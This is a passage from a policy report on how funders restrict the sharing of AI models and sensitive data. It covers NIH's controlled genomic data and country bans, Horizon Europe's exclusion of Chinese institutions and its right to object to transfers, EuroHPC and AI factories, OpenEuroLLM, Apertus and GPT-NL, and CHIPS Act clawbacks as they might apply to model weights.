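NIH could also keep both the data and the model on a system that it supervises. It already does this with imputation servers, which fill in the missing letters of a user's DNA data by comparing the data with a reference panel built from controlled data (NIH, 2025). Users upload their data and get encrypted results but never receive the panel, and the server deletes the data after seven days. A generative model could work in the same way, like any closed-weight model behind a service, but attackers can still extract training data through queries, as the ChatGPT experiment showed.

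Researchers using data from All of Us, NIH's large health study of volunteers, work in an online workspace whose rules forbid them to download detailed records about individuals. Auditors from the health department's inspector general got past this rule by ticking a box to confirm that they understood it, according to Digital Health Insights. The workspace's operator admitted that its software could not automatically tell sensitive files from harmless ones. The inspector general recommended a control to prevent such downloads and recorded it as implemented in April 2026. Model weights are harder to check than a table of patients, because nobody can tell by looking at them whether they contain someone's genome.

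The main drawback is that results are harder to reproduce. To check a published result, a scientist needs approval, an account and computing time in the same workspace, and cannot check it at all if the original team has closed its project and deleted the model. In comments summarised by AMIA (2026), the American Medical Informatics Association urged NIH to support reproducible AI development within controlled environments. It also suggested federated analysis, in which institutions keep their own data and exchange only results or model updates. This avoids pooling the records, but the finished model may still have memorised some of them.

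Some teams can avoid the problem by using open data. The 1000 Genomes Project published the DNA of more than 2,500 volunteers who agreed to its open release, and the NIH notice does not restrict models trained only on such data. But the project collected no health information, so its data are of little use for learning which variants cause disease.

### Countries of concern

Five days after the notice on models, NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) banned access from certain countries. NIH (2025) later summarised the ban as covering institutions located in countries of concern. These are China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. The Genesis agreements list Belarus but not Cuba or Venezuela.

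The ban draws on a 2024 executive order on Americans' sensitive personal data and a Justice Department rule that implements it. The rule concerns commercial transactions, but NIH went further and also refused academic users. According to Fierce Biotech's *NIH blocks researchers in China, Russia and other countries from multiple databases*, the Justice Department had said that an American researcher could share data with a colleague in a country of concern if there was no sale, licence or similar deal. NIH probably did not need the rule's authority to refuse academic users, since its data agreement already lets it reject a request for any reason.

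Together, the two measures mean that an American team cannot lawfully give a university in Shanghai the weights of a model trained on the protected data, because the university cannot become an approved user. Like the ACCESS rules for supercomputer users, the ban depends on where people work rather than on their citizenship.

In September 2025 NIH extended the policy to blood, tissue and other human samples, which a foreign laboratory could otherwise have sequenced. Ropes & Gray's *National Institutes of Health Announces New Restrictions* (2025) reports that the policy bars direct and indirect sharing, with limited exceptions.

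### Guidance still to come

NIH described its restriction on models as a temporary pause. In May 2025 it asked the public how serious the risk of leakage was and which techniques could reduce it, with responses due by 16 July. It has since published the responses in *Previously Released Compiled Public Comments*, but as of early December 2026, 20 months into the pause, it does not seem to have issued the promised guidance.

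NIH has rewritten much of the surrounding policy but has not settled how to treat models. NIH's *Controlled-Access Data Repository Guidebook* (2025) sets standard terms for all its controlled repositories, including those that hold no genomic data. The standard clauses on transfer and destruction cover the datasets but do not mention derivatives. A model trained on brain scans from one of these repositories may therefore fall outside the rule, even though some of the clearest evidence of memorisation comes from medical images.

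In December 2025 NIH proposed a new policy on which human data its researchers must keep under controlled access. The draft lists 11 types, including genomic data, personal health data and images of the face or head. Researchers could share these openly only with participants' explicit consent and a finding of very low risk, or where a law or international agreement provided for it. NIH also offered to let approved users build their own imputation servers if a federal agency funded or ran them. The draft's requirements do not mention trained models.

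The consultation closed in March 2026 with 142 responses, which NIH published in *Compiled Public Comments on the Request for Information*. In two early responses, professors at the Los Angeles and San Diego campuses of the University of California objected that the computer-security standard NIH requires of institutions holding the data was too burdensome for data without names. One warned that poorer institutions could not readily meet it. The Federation of American Societies for Experimental Biology asked NIH to clarify what institutions would have to do, as Randolph (2026) reports in *FASEB Responds to Proposed NIH Controlled-Access Data Policy*. NIH does not appear to have adopted a final policy.

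NIH changed its award terms in April 2026 for developers who build software and platforms for the repositories. *Update to Standard Language for Developer Terms of Access* (2026) requires developers to destroy derivatives when they close a project, but its examples of derivatives are still DNA variants and imputed data. Unlike an ordinary flow-down clause, the terms also bind a developer's partners directly to NIH. A partner without federal funding must sign a contract containing NIH's terms, get NIH's approval and co-sign the data agreement. NIH can also ask a court for an injunction against a breach.

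### Detecting a kept copy

When a project closes, NIH relies on the researcher and the university to confirm that they have destroyed the data. Another NIH repository, run by NIDDK, has both certify this on a form called the *Certificate of Destruction/Disposition*. Neither procedure would reveal a weights file on a personal drive, which could easily hold one, since a DNA model with a billion weights takes up only about two gigabytes.

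GAO, the audit office of Congress, examined violations that NIH had confirmed between July 2018 and May 2024. They included research outside the approved project, compromised servers and access by unapproved people. NIH had learned of them from researchers' progress reports, users who reported themselves and whistleblowers. NIH had no procedure for comprehensively monitoring compliance, and GAO recommended that it develop one. NIH's workload makes such monitoring difficult, as it had approved 42,292 access requests by July 2018 (NIH, 2018).

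Unlike most funders, NIH holds the original data, so if a suspicious model appeared online, it could run a membership inference test. This would compare the model's predictions on protected genomes with its predictions on similar genomes from elsewhere. A clear difference would suggest that someone had trained the model on the protected data, but would not show who. To identify the source, NIH could plant a few different invented records in each user's copy of the data, then test which ones the model had been trained on. Geneticists might well object to even a few invented records in their data.

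The test works only on models that NIH can query, so it would miss a copy that a researcher uses privately. It also works best on models that have memorised a great deal. A model trained with strong differential privacy would probably pass, but keeping it would do the volunteers the least harm.

NIH can punish violations more credibly than it can detect them. It can cut off a researcher's or a whole university's access to all NIH controlled data, which could end a genetics laboratory's main line of work. This gives universities good reason to check their own closed projects, and they can search their servers, which NIH cannot easily do. Losing access would matter much less to a researcher who has already left for a company.

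## European Union research grants and supercomputers

NIH can set strict terms because it holds data that researchers cannot get elsewhere, whereas the European Union mainly offers money and computing time. Its research programme, Horizon Europe, has a budget of about €93.5 billion for 2021 to 2027. The programme excludes some foreign organisations from its projects, and in some projects the funder can also block a sale of the results outside Europe. However, the funder can seldom stop a team from publishing a model's weights.

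### Who may join a project

Article 22 of the programme's regulation, republished with its latest amendments (European Union, 2025), allows an organisation from any country to take part in a project unless the conditions of a particular call rule it out. Most projects need a consortium of at least three organisations from different countries, with one in an EU member state and the other two in member states or associated countries. Associated countries are non-EU states that have an agreement to join the programme, such as the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Canada and South Korea.

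Organisations in other countries normally pay their own costs, unless their country is on a list of low- and middle-income countries. China is not on the list, so a Chinese university that joins a project usually brings its own money. Excluding the university mostly denies it a place in the team and access to its partners' unpublished work. Partners with a grant must share, free of charge, any results that another partner needs for its tasks.

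Two paragraphs of Article 22 let the European Commission, the EU's executive, narrow this openness:

- Article 22(5) applies to projects that affect the EU's strategic assets, interests, autonomy or security. The Commission can limit these to member states, or to member states and named other countries. In exceptional cases it can also exclude a company based in Europe that a non-associated country, or an organisation from one, controls.
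- Article 22(6) lets the Commission add other criteria, including where an organisation is established, if the policy or the nature of the project justifies them.

The Commission uses these powers in its work programmes, which list the calls for proposals. It adopted the €14 billion programme for 2026 and 2027 in December 2025, according to *Horizon Europe work programme for 2026-2027* (2025) by HaDEA, the EU agency that manages the health and digital projects.

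Article 22(5) can also affect allies. British researchers could not join most quantum calls in 2024 or most space calls in 2026 and 2027, according to a statement reported in Times Higher Education's *New Horizon Europe rules could 'weaken collaboration with UK'*. Leading British and German universities want associated countries to have equal access in the next programme, which starts in 2028. *FP10 Position on Novel Association*, from the research funders' association Science Europe, proposes a category of close partners that could join all calls by default. Countries would qualify by meeting criteria such as protection of intellectual property and respect for academic freedom.

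### The exclusion of Chinese institutions

Chinese organisations have been barred since 2023 from Horizon Europe's "innovation actions", which build and test products or processes that are close to the market, according to SMARTmania's Czech account, *Konec evropské naivity?*. The work programme for 2026 and 2027 extends the ban to most "research and innovation actions", which produce new knowledge or test whether a technology is feasible. Science Business reported in November 2025 that an early draft would have excluded Chinese organisations from the health, security and digital parts of the programme, about half of the total.

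The European Commission's *Horizon Europe Work Programme 2026-2027 General Annexes* bar organisations established in China from innovation actions. These organisations may join research and innovation actions only if the call allows it or belongs to an exempt theme, such as democracy, cultural heritage, climate science, biodiversity, food systems, oceans or soil. The ban applies to every role, including subcontractor and partner without grant funding. The Commission may make exceptions case by case "for justified reasons", which it does not define.

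Universities that China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology runs or supervises cannot join any project under the work programme, even on an exempt theme. These include the "Seven Sons of National Defence", which also featured in the dispute over American supercomputers. The Commission can also exclude companies controlled from China but based elsewhere, including in Europe. It can do so only for innovation actions in ten critical technology areas, including AI, and only if the call contains this rule. UKRO's *Summary of EC Webinar on Novelties in the Implementation Strategy* describes the rule this way, though some press reports gave the impression that every applicant in a sensitive field had to prove its partners were free of Chinese control.

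A university in Shanghai cannot join a research and innovation action on AI, but a German subsidiary of a Chinese company apparently can, unless the Commission has used Article 22(5) to restrict the call.

Most of the new money for AI goes to research and innovation actions. The European Commission's *Horizon Europe Work Programme 2026-2027 Horizontal Activities* (2025) sets aside €27.8 million in 2026 and €32 million in 2027 for such projects on AI in science, including automated scientific discovery. The general exclusion applies to these projects but not to a further €30 million for doctoral networks in the same field, because the networks count as training. A Chinese university outside the ministry's control could therefore help train Europe's doctoral students in AI for science, unless the detailed conditions prevent it. A draft of the Commission's *Horizon Europe Work Programme 2026-2027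 Digital, Industry and Space* also lists a "Frontier AI Initiative" as a research and innovation action for 2027. It classes a topic called "International cooperation in AI" as an innovation action, which would close the topic to China.

The rules apply to organisations, so a Chinese citizen employed by a Danish university can work on any of these projects. NSF's rules for supercomputer accounts are similar but rely on lists of particular institutions. The European test is easier to apply, because an organisation's address is public, but it also excludes Chinese institutes that nobody has accused of wrongdoing. The test doesn't cover every EU grant, because the European Research Council (ERC), which funds individual scientists, and several industrial partnerships have their own work programmes.

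### Reasons, objections and participation

The Commission traces the policy to 2019, when the EU and China began work on a joint roadmap for scientific cooperation. The talks made some progress on the conditions for research but little on those for innovation. The Commission also objects to Chinese policies that it believes encourage the unwanted transfer of intellectual property. These include the industrial plan Made in China 2025 and "civil military fusion", a strategy under which civilian research is meant to serve the armed forces.

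The failure of the innovation talks is a good reason to close innovation actions, where a partner may gain a commercial product, but a weaker reason to close research projects, because the talks had gone better on research. The case for the 2026 extension therefore depends mostly on the risk of technology transfer.

Joy Zhang, a sociologist at the University of Kent, considers the EU's concerns justified but the measure excessive. She argues that intellectual property theft is more common between companies than between researchers, according to TechRider's *Colaborarea științifică UE-China este tot mai încordată*, a Romanian summary of a *Nature* report. If she is right, the Commission has been stricter with universities, where theft is less common, than with Chinese-owned companies in Europe, which can still join some research projects.

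VnEconomy's *EU cấm tổ chức Trung Quốc xin tài trợ*, a Vietnamese account of *South China Morning Post* reporting, includes other researchers' reactions. Cao Cong of the University of Nottingham was not surprised, since the EU had long complained that China's state programmes were not really open to Europeans. Denis Simon of the Quincy Institute, an American think tank, expected Europe to lose access to Chinese talent and Chinese researchers to lose access to advanced European laboratories. Wu Ji, a senior Chinese space scientist, thought the policy would do China little harm and might isolate Europe.

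Science and Technology Daily's *Excluding China from 'Horizon Europe' Backfires* (2026) makes a similar argument, citing China's strength in quantum research and 6G patents. The newspaper is a Chinese state publication, but it raises a fair question about what Europe gives up, since Europe loses more by excluding a partner that is ahead in a field than one that is behind.

There is little evidence yet on how participation has changed. Chinese institutions were involved in about 107 Horizon Europe projects by the end of 2025, according to Science and Technology Daily, but there seems to be no comparable count under the new rules. Specialists expected a limited effect because cooperation in some of the affected fields was already at a historic low, according to *EU bans Chinese bodies from critical tech programmes including AI and chips* in News Express. Li Tang of Fudan University in Shanghai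 told *Nature* that overall collaboration between Europe and China was continuing at a similar level. Both could be true, since scientists can write papers together without sharing a grant.

Grants also take time to appear in the statistics. The Commission allows about eight months between a call's deadline and when grant agreements are signed. The first call for AI in science closed on 21 April 2026, so the winners were due to sign around the end of the year.

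The EU and China still cooperate on research in the exempt fields. In July 2026, Chinese state media reported that the two sides had signed an agreement on joint research for 2025 to 2027 (Dang, 2026, *China, EU pushing ahead on joint research despite trade tensions*). It covers food, agriculture, climate and biodiversity. Global Times' *China and EU deepen intergovernmental sci-tech cooperation on climate change* reports that China will pay through its national research programme and the EU through Horizon Europe. In the same article, a Fudan professor suggests AI as the next field for cooperation, but current rules largely prevent this.

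### The right to object

Article 38 of the Horizon Europe regulation gives "beneficiaries", the organisations that sign the grant agreement, ownership of the results they generate, and Article 40 lets them sell or license those results. The regulation's definition of results includes data and information that no intellectual property right protects, so model weights count as results whether or not copyright covers them. The question of whether copyright covers weights causes trouble in the Genesis agreements.

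Article 40(4) sets the main limit on foreign transfers. Where justified, the grant agreement must let the funder object to a transfer of ownership or an exclusive licence if the owners received EU money, the recipient is established in a non-associated country, and the deal is not in the EU's interests. An exclusive licence lets only one licensee use the results.

The European Commission's *HE MGA* (2026), the model agreement for Horizon Europe grants, requires the owner of project results to notify the funder before the deal, specify which results it covers, describe the buyer and its plans, and assess the likely effect on EU interests. The funder then has 60 days to object or ask for more information, and the deal cannot go ahead in the meantime. The funder may also approve the deal with conditions. Its right to object lasts until four years after the project ends.

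The right to object exists only in grants whose call provides for it. The European Research Council (ERC) has included it since its 2024 call for advanced grants, according to the ERC's *Managing Intellectual Property*, which says the aim is to keep results in the EU "for at least a certain period". Owners can ask in advance for a waiver for a named recipient if there are safeguards for EU interests. IHI, the EU's health research partnership with industry, offers a template letter for such requests. There appears to be no public count of objections, so it is hard to tell whether the right stops deals or only delays them.

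Under the ordinary version, a team can grant a non-exclusive licence to a company anywhere without telling the funder. There are two exceptions:

- In nuclear research under Euratom, the EU's atomic energy programme, the right to object also covers non-exclusive licences.
- If a call restricts participation or control for strategic or security reasons, the team needs approval *before* it transfers ownership or grants any licence to an organisation in a country that is not eligible under the call. The clause sets no end date and no deadline for the funder's answer.

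All of these clauses predate the 2026 rules on China and appear in the European Commission's *Annex 5 Specific Rules* (2022). The second exception closely follows the wording of Article 22(5). The general exclusion of Chinese institutions relies instead on Article 22(6), so it probably does not add this stricter clause to an ordinary AI research grant.

Calls that restrict foreign control can also limit which base model a team starts from. The team may not use existing material that a non-eligible country, or a company from one, controls in a way that would limit the use of the results. A foreign open-weight model whose licence forbids some commercial uses could fall under this rule. The team must also make sure its results are free of such control, unless the funder agrees otherwise.

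### Selling a model and publishing it

Suppose a Belgian university, a Spanish research institute and an Estonian start-up use a Horizon Europe grant to train a model that plans the movements of warehouse robots. The call gives the Commission the right to object. An American robotics company offers to buy the model. The United States is not an associated country, so the team must notify the Commission, which can block the sale and could also block an exclusive licence.

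The American company could instead ask for a non-exclusive licence, which the team can grant without notifying the Commission. The company would receive the same file and could run and modify the model, but it could not stop European competitors from getting a licence too. The company could also try to buy the whole start-up. The start-up's share of the rights would then stay with an Estonian company under a new owner. The right to object covers sales of results and does not mention sales of companies.

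If the team rejects the offer and posts the weights under an open licence, the right to object does not apply, because a licence that grants the same permission to everyone is non-exclusive. The regulation requires teams to disseminate their results as soon as feasible, subject to intellectual property, security rules and legitimate interests. The American company and the Shanghai university that could not join the project can both download the model for free the same day.

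The other partners have more power to stop the release than the Commission does. They must receive advance notice, and any of them can object by showing that publication would significantly harm its legitimate interests. If the three own the model jointly, each can license it without the others' agreement only if the licence is non-exclusive and gives no right to sub-license. A partner that does so must pay the others fair compensation. Common open licences allow sub-licensing, so the start-up would need the other two to agree.

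If the call was open only to EU and associated countries for security reasons, however, a non-exclusive licence to the American company would need approval. An open licence would apparently need it too, because it licenses people in every country. But the clause was clearly written for individual deals, since the request must describe the licensee in detail, and nobody can do that for everyone an open licence covers. A careful team would ask for permission before publishing anything.

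| What the team does | Ordinary call | Call with the right to object | Call restricted for strategic or security reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sells the model to the American company | Funder has no veto | Funder can block it | Needs approval first |
| Grants it an exclusive licence | Funder has no veto | Funder can block it | Needs approval first |
| Grants it a non-exclusive licence | Funder has no veto | Funder has no veto | Needs approval first |
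| Publishes the weights under an open licence | Funder has no veto | Funder has no veto | Apparently needs approval first |
| Keeps the weights and sells access online | Funder has no veto | Funder has no veto | Probably no veto, since the customer gets no licence to the model itself |

The right to object works reasonably well as industrial policy. It stops a foreign company from acquiring sole control of something European taxpayers paid for, a risk that publication does not create. It does much less for security, the ERC's other stated purpose for it, because a hostile state does not need exclusive rights to use a model and may be willing to use it without a licence.

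A team that breaks the rules risks a smaller grant, which may not deter a start-up with a valuable model to sell.

### EuroHPC supercomputers and AI factories

The EU also supplies computing time through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, a partnership between the EU, European countries and industry. EuroHPC buys supercomputers together with the countries that host them, including LUMI in Finland, Leonardo in Italy and JUPITER in Germany. The EU's share of the time on each machine is proportional to its share of the cost, up to half on the largest. The host country, or the group of countries that co-financed the machine, allocates the rest, so users of the same computer may have gained access under different rules.

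A 2021 regulation reserves the EU's share of supercomputer time mainly for users in member states and in countries associated with the EU's research or digital programmes. The work should be mostly civilian. Scientists apply through calls, experts review their applications, and they pay nothing for access. Companies can buy time for commercial work, but the regulation capped such work at a fifth of the EU's share.

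The EU amended the regulation in 2024 to create AI factories. Each combines a supercomputer suited to AI with data, training and technical support, and start-ups and small companies have priority. By October 2025, EuroHPC had selected 19 factories and 13 "antennas", smaller centres that give users in other countries remote access to a factory's computers. Several antennas are outside the EU, including one each in the United Kingdom and Switzerland.

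Companies can apply to the factories at three levels. "Playground" access gives beginners up to 5,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour), "Fast lane" access gives more experienced users up to 50,000, and larger projects have a separate track. EuroHPC aims to decide on the smaller requests within days, which helps start-ups but leaves little time to investigate who is behind them. Even 5,000 GPU-hours would keep eight chips running for 26 days, enough to fine-tune a fairly large open-weight model.

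EuroHPC mainly checks where an applicant is established. This is a stricter starting point than the American ACCESS system's, which lets project leaders add collaborators abroad. But a foreign group's European subsidiary can meet the test unless EuroHPC also checks ownership for that call. EuroHPC does not generally restrict what users do with a finished model, and it expects users in its scientific calls to publish results.

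In January 2026 the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, amended the regulation again to let EuroHPC support AI gigafactories. The Commission envisaged sites with around 100,000 advanced chips each, about four times as many as the largest AI factories. Private consortia would build and run them, and public money would cover less than half the cost.

Public bodies will therefore have less direct control over a gigafactory's customers than EuroHPC has over the users of its own machines. They can set terms for the computing time they pay for, but the operator will want to sell the rest. To keep certain foreign customers off these sites, the EU will have to write restrictions into its agreements with the operators or rely on general law. Checking who owns the consortium would not be enough, because a wholly European operator could still rent chips to a customer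 anywhere.

### OpenEuroLLM, Apertus and GPT-NL

Three publicly funded language models show what European developers do with their weights when the choice is largely theirs.

OpenEuroLLM is a three-year project that began in February 2025 with a budget of €37.4 million, of which the EU is paying about €20.6 million. Charles University in Prague coordinates some 20 universities, companies and computing centres, which are building a family of models for all the EU's official languages and several others and training them on EuroHPC supercomputers. The EU's share comes from the Digital Europe Programme, which has its own rules, so Horizon Europe's right to object does not apply. The EU had asked for an open-source model, so blocking publication would contradict its own request.

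The project plans to release its models with the weights, training code and documentation. It published a set of small reference models in 2025 under a permissive licence, and its main models are due before the project ends in early 2028. The partners include Silo AI, a Finnish laboratory that the American chip company AMD bought in 2024. The EU's China rules do not exclude American-owned partners, whereas the Genesis Mission bars most foreign organisations from its awards.

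Two Swiss federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus in September 2025, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. They trained it on Alps, a Swiss public supercomputer. Its licence, the permissive Apache 2.0, has no binding limits on use, unlike that of the earlier BLOOM model. The developers also published the training code, the methods for assembling the data, and intermediate versions of the model.

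Before releasing the model, the Apertus team excluded training data from websites whose owners had objected to AI training, and changed the training method to make the model less likely to memorise text word for word. To handle later requests to remove personal data, the team planned to publish a filter for the model's output and advised users to check for updates every six months. Users do not have to install the filter, and the team does not know everyone who holds a copy of the model.

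The Dutch government is funding GPT-NL with €13.5 million. The developers are the applied research institute TNO, the Netherlands Forensic Institute, and SURF, which provides computing for Dutch universities. They set out to train the model from scratch using only data they had the right to use. In 2025, Dutch news publishers agreed to contribute their archives in return for a share of the income from the model.

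That bargain rules out giving the weights away under a licence such as Apache 2.0, because there would be no licence fees to share. GPT-NL's developers chose a controlled licence, under which all users sign terms and commercial users pay. They began training in 2025 and aimed for a first release in 2026. Because users sign terms, the developers know who received the weights and can sue a licensee that passes them on. The licence does not bind a stranger who obtains a leaked copy, though the developers might have a claim under copyright or trade-secret law.

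The limits on GPT-NL come from its data suppliers and apply equally to Dutch and Chinese companies. A funder could use the same method, a named list of licensees, to keep a model within Europe, but it would lose most of the outside testing and reuse that Apertus gets by letting anyone download it.

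## CHIPS Act grants and repayment when technology is shared

A US chipmaker that takes money under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 and then shares sensitive know-how with a Chinese company has to repay its whole award, a much heavier penalty than a European research grant carries. The act set aside $39 billion for building and expanding chip factories in the United States, with two conditions that last for years after the company has spent the money, one on expanding factories in countries of concern and one on sharing technology. Both appear in the U.S. Code's *Semiconductor incentives* section. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that runs the programme, filled in the details in *Preventing the Improper Use of CHIPS Act Funding* (2023). The act generally requires Commerce to recover the money, while the Genesis agreements only allow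 the Department of Energy to recover a payment.

### Expanding a factory abroad

For ten years after the award, the recipient may not make any "significant transaction" that materially expands chipmaking capacity in China, Iran, North Korea or Russia. The commerce secretary can add other countries, and each award agreement defines which transactions are significant. The ban also covers the recipient's corporate group, which generally means companies linked by at least 80 per cent ownership.

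Building a new factory always counts as a material expansion. An existing factory can increase its capacity by up to 5 per cent over the ten years, according to NIST's *Frequently Asked Questions*. A Chinese plant that could process a million wafers (the silicon discs used to make chips) a year when its owner signed the agreement could therefore add 50,000. The rules are looser for older "legacy" chips, which for processors means the 28-nanometre generation, introduced around 2011, or earlier. An existing legacy plant can grow by about 10 per cent. A company can also build a new legacy plant if at least 85 per cent of its output, by value, ends up in products used in the country of concern.

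Only growth from added floor space or production lines counts towards these limits. Companies had complained that the draft rule would penalise routine equipment upgrades, and NIST agreed to measure physical additions instead, partly because they are "substantially easier to monitor".

### Sharing technology

The second condition lasts for the term of the award, which the award documents set. During that time the recipient may not knowingly engage in joint research or technology licensing with a foreign entity of concern on a technology that raises national security concerns. The rule defines each part of this:

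- A *foreign entity of concern* includes any organisation based in one of the four countries, any organisation in which their governments, companies or residents together hold at least 25 per cent of the votes, board seats or equity, and anyone on the Entity List. A Chinese citizen counts while in China but not while working lawfully in the United States or South Korea.
- *Joint research* is any research and development that two or more parties undertake together.
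- *Technology licensing* is an express or implied contract under which one party sells, licenses or otherwise makes available trade secrets or know-how to another.
- The *technologies that raise concerns* are electronics that US export law controls for national security or regional stability, plus a list of chip types, such as those for quantum computers and those hardened against radiation. The secretary can add any other technology.
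- A company acts *knowingly* if it is aware of a high probability that the facts are as they are. Deliberately avoiding the facts also counts.

The Genesis agreements give no such percentage.

The rule excludes work on international technical standards, because Chinese and American companies sit on the same standards bodies and US companies would have lost their place there under a ban. It excludes patent licences too, since a patent is already a public document. It also excludes research within a corporate group, customer support, and sharing designs with a contractor that will manufacture or package the recipient's chips.

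Companies also asked for an exemption for fundamental research and published information, like the one in export law. NIST refused because partners who start with public material may improve on it together, which would benefit the foreign partner. A US chipmaker could therefore post a paper online for anyone in China to read, but could lose its award by working with a Chinese institute to develop the paper's ideas. NIST deliberately made the condition broader than export law, and an export licence does not exempt a company from it.

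### Notice, review and repayment

A recipient must notify Commerce before any significant transaction that might expand a factory in a country of concern, even if it believes an exception applies. Its chief executive or an equivalent officer certifies the notice. Commerce has 90 days to make an initial decision, though this period pauses while it waits for information. The company then has 14 days to ask for reconsideration, and Commerce has 60 days to answer. If Commerce still rejects the deal, the company has 45 days to certify that it has abandoned it. A company that goes ahead anyway owes the full award, but Commerce can waive repayment if the company signs a mitigation agreement accepting measures to reduce the risk.

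The rule does not require advance notice of a research or licensing deal. Commerce can open a review based on information from anyone, including a competitor or a former employee, and the company has three business days to answer questions unless it gets an extension. The company has 14 days to contest an initial finding, and Commerce must make its final decision within 45 days of that finding. If Commerce finds a breach, it must recover the full amount of the award. Companies asked for a mitigation option, but NIST answered that the statute did not allow one.

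Commerce has more discretion if a parent or sister company, rather than the recipient, signs a technology-sharing deal. It can require anything from a mitigation agreement to repayment of the full award. Without this provision, a corporation could have one subsidiary take the grant and another sign a licence with a Chinese company.

### A licence deal in numbers

Suppose a company that has received a $400 million award signs a $60 million contract to teach a manufacturer in Shenzhen how to make silicon carbide power chips. Silicon carbide is on the list of sensitive chip types. Companies had asked NIST to remove it because it is common in commercial products and export law did not control some of these chips on security grounds, but NIST kept it.

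A former employee tells Commerce about the contract. On 1 June, Commerce makes an initial finding that the company broke the condition, and it can suspend any other CHIPS money from that day. The company has until 15 June to contest the finding, and Commerce must decide by 16 July. If Commerce confirms the breach, the company owes $400 million plus interest from the date of the final notice. The rule does not set an interest rate, but at 5 per cent the debt would grow by $20 million a year.

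Small changes to the deal produce quite different results:

| Change to the deal | Repayment |
|---|---|
| None | $400 million |
| The company licenses only its patents | Nothing |
| The buyer is a Dutch firm in which a Chinese state fund holds 15 per cent and a Chinese company 12 per cent | $400 million, because the stakes add up to 27 per cent |
| The recipient's sister company signs the contract | Up to $400 million, at Commerce's discretion |
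| The recipient's award was only $24 million | $24 million |

Even if the whole $60 million were profit, the original deal would lose money on average if the chance of having to repay were above 15 per cent. With the $24 million award, the company would still be $36 million ahead even if Commerce always caught it. The penalty depends on the size of the grant and not on the value of what the company shared, so it deters large recipients much more than small ones. Rocket Lab's award is worth up to $24 million, while TSMC's Arizona subsidiary can receive up to $11.6 billion, including loans. A small recipient would still have to consider its reputation and any penalties under other laws.

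### Whether Commerce has used the clawbacks

Commerce does not appear to have used either clawback. The Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026) found no award that Commerce had publicly withdrawn or reduced as of July 2026. By January 2025, 19 companies had received awards worth up to $30.7 billion, plus $5.5 billion in loans.

This is weak evidence that the conditions deter anyone. Commerce announced the first final award only in September 2024, and a Chinese partnership that began before the 2023 rule can continue if the award agreement lists it. Commerce must tell Congress about a breach of the factory condition within 60 days of finding it, but the law keeps company records confidential, so the public might not learn of a case that ended in a mitigation agreement. NIST also expected "few, if any" violations.

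### Intel's shares

The Commerce Department has been more willing to renegotiate awards than to recover them. In November 2024 it awarded Intel about $7.9 billion for US factories, to be paid as the company met project milestones. Nine months later the government agreed to convert the unpaid part into shares. Intel would issue 433.3 million, or 9.9 per cent of the company, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Takes Nearly 10% Intel Stake, Clinching Unorthodox Deal* (2025). In return the government would provide $8.9 billion, which Intel described as $5.7 billion in unpaid CHIPS grants and $3.2 billion from Secure Enclave, a programme to make chips for the military. Intel had already received $2.2 billion in grants.

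Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing with the US securities regulator, shows that Notebookcheck was only partly right in reporting that officials would remove clawback terms from the money already paid. On 27 August 2025, Commerce paid Intel $5.695 billion and dropped the milestones, the government's share of unexpectedly high cash flow from the projects, and workforce requirements beyond those in ordinary law. Intel certified that it had already spent at least $7.865 billion on eligible costs.

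The limits on foreign factories, joint research and licensing still apply to Intel, which may have to repay some or all of its awards if it breaks them. Intel also still cannot spend the money on dividends or share buybacks, or make change-of-control deals with foreign entities of concern. The technology limits come from the statute, so Commerce probably could not have dropped them by agreement. A condition that exists only in a contract is less secure because the two sides can agree to change it.

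The conversion weakened Commerce's position in one respect. Commerce had been able to withhold billions of dollars until Intel met its targets, but it has now paid out the factory award and would have to recover the money from a company that the government partly owns. If a full $7.9 billion repayment reduced Intel's market value by the same amount, a 9.9 per cent stake would lose about $780 million.

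The government has little control over Intel's technology through its shares, because it has no board seat and generally votes with the directors. It also obtained a warrant to buy up to about 240 million more shares at $20 each, which it can use only if Intel's ownership of its chip-manufacturing business falls below 51 per cent. A sale of that business, like a factory expansion, would be easy to detect.

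### Changes to other awards

Other renegotiations have mostly concerned how much companies invest and what they build. In June 2025, Commerce added $275 million to the award of Micron, a memory-chip maker that had promised to invest more of its own money. On 14 October 2026 it redirected up to $955 million of GlobalFoundries' award towards products including silicon photonics chips, which use light to carry data (ExecutiveGov's *Commerce Plans $389M CHIPS R&D Awards for Power Chips*). Silicon photonics is on the list of sensitive chip types, so GlobalFoundries would risk its award by licensing the resulting know-how to a Chinese manufacturer.

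The Department of Commerce now regularly asks for shares when it makes new awards. In July 2026 it signed letters of intent with seven companies for $874 million of research funding, in return for a minority stake in each. In October it announced up to $389 million for another four companies on similar terms.

In June 2026 the Department of Commerce awarded $500 million in CHIPS research money to SandboxAQ, whose AI platform searches for new materials for chip production. The clawback rule probably does not apply to this award automatically, because it covers awards from the factory programme and the research programme has a separate legal basis. Commerce could write similar terms into the agreement, but it would have to decide how they apply to an AI model.

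### Applying a clawback to model weights

NIST expected the factory condition to be easy to enforce. The trade press follows chip investments closely, and a new plant needs expensive equipment and several years of work, so NIST thought it unlikely that an expansion "would go unnoticed". A technology licence is easier to hide, but it still involves a contract, payments and usually months of contact between engineers, which auditors, employees and competitors could notice.

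If a company sold its model weights to a Chinese buyer, the sale would leave a contract and payments, as a deal for chip know-how does, and a clawback might work about as well. It might be harder to enforce if an engineer copied the weights to a partner's server, because there would be no contract or payment to trace.

The word "knowingly" would also exclude many of the most likely losses. The law firm Orrick concluded in *CHIPS Act What Companies Need to Know* (2022), an early reading of the statute, that the technology clawback required several deliberate acts by the recipient and was not meant for unintentional ones. A developer whose weights were stolen would therefore probably owe nothing, even if its security had been poor. An agency that wanted developers to guard their weights would need a separate security requirement with its own penalty.

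A company can also abandon a half-built factory or end a know-how licence before the licensee has learned the whole process. But sharing model weights gives the recipient the whole model at once, so repayment would only punish the developer.

It is also unclear how the licensing definition would treat an open release. An open licence is arguably a contract with everyone who downloads the model, and the developer knows that some of them will be in China. But published weights are no longer a trade secret, and NIST excluded patents because they are public. An agency that borrowed the clause would need to settle this in its wording, as the Genesis agreements try to do by exempting public licences. It would also need to address remote use, because the CHIPS rule exempts ordinary licences to use a product that the recipient sells, and a paid account with an online model could well qualify.

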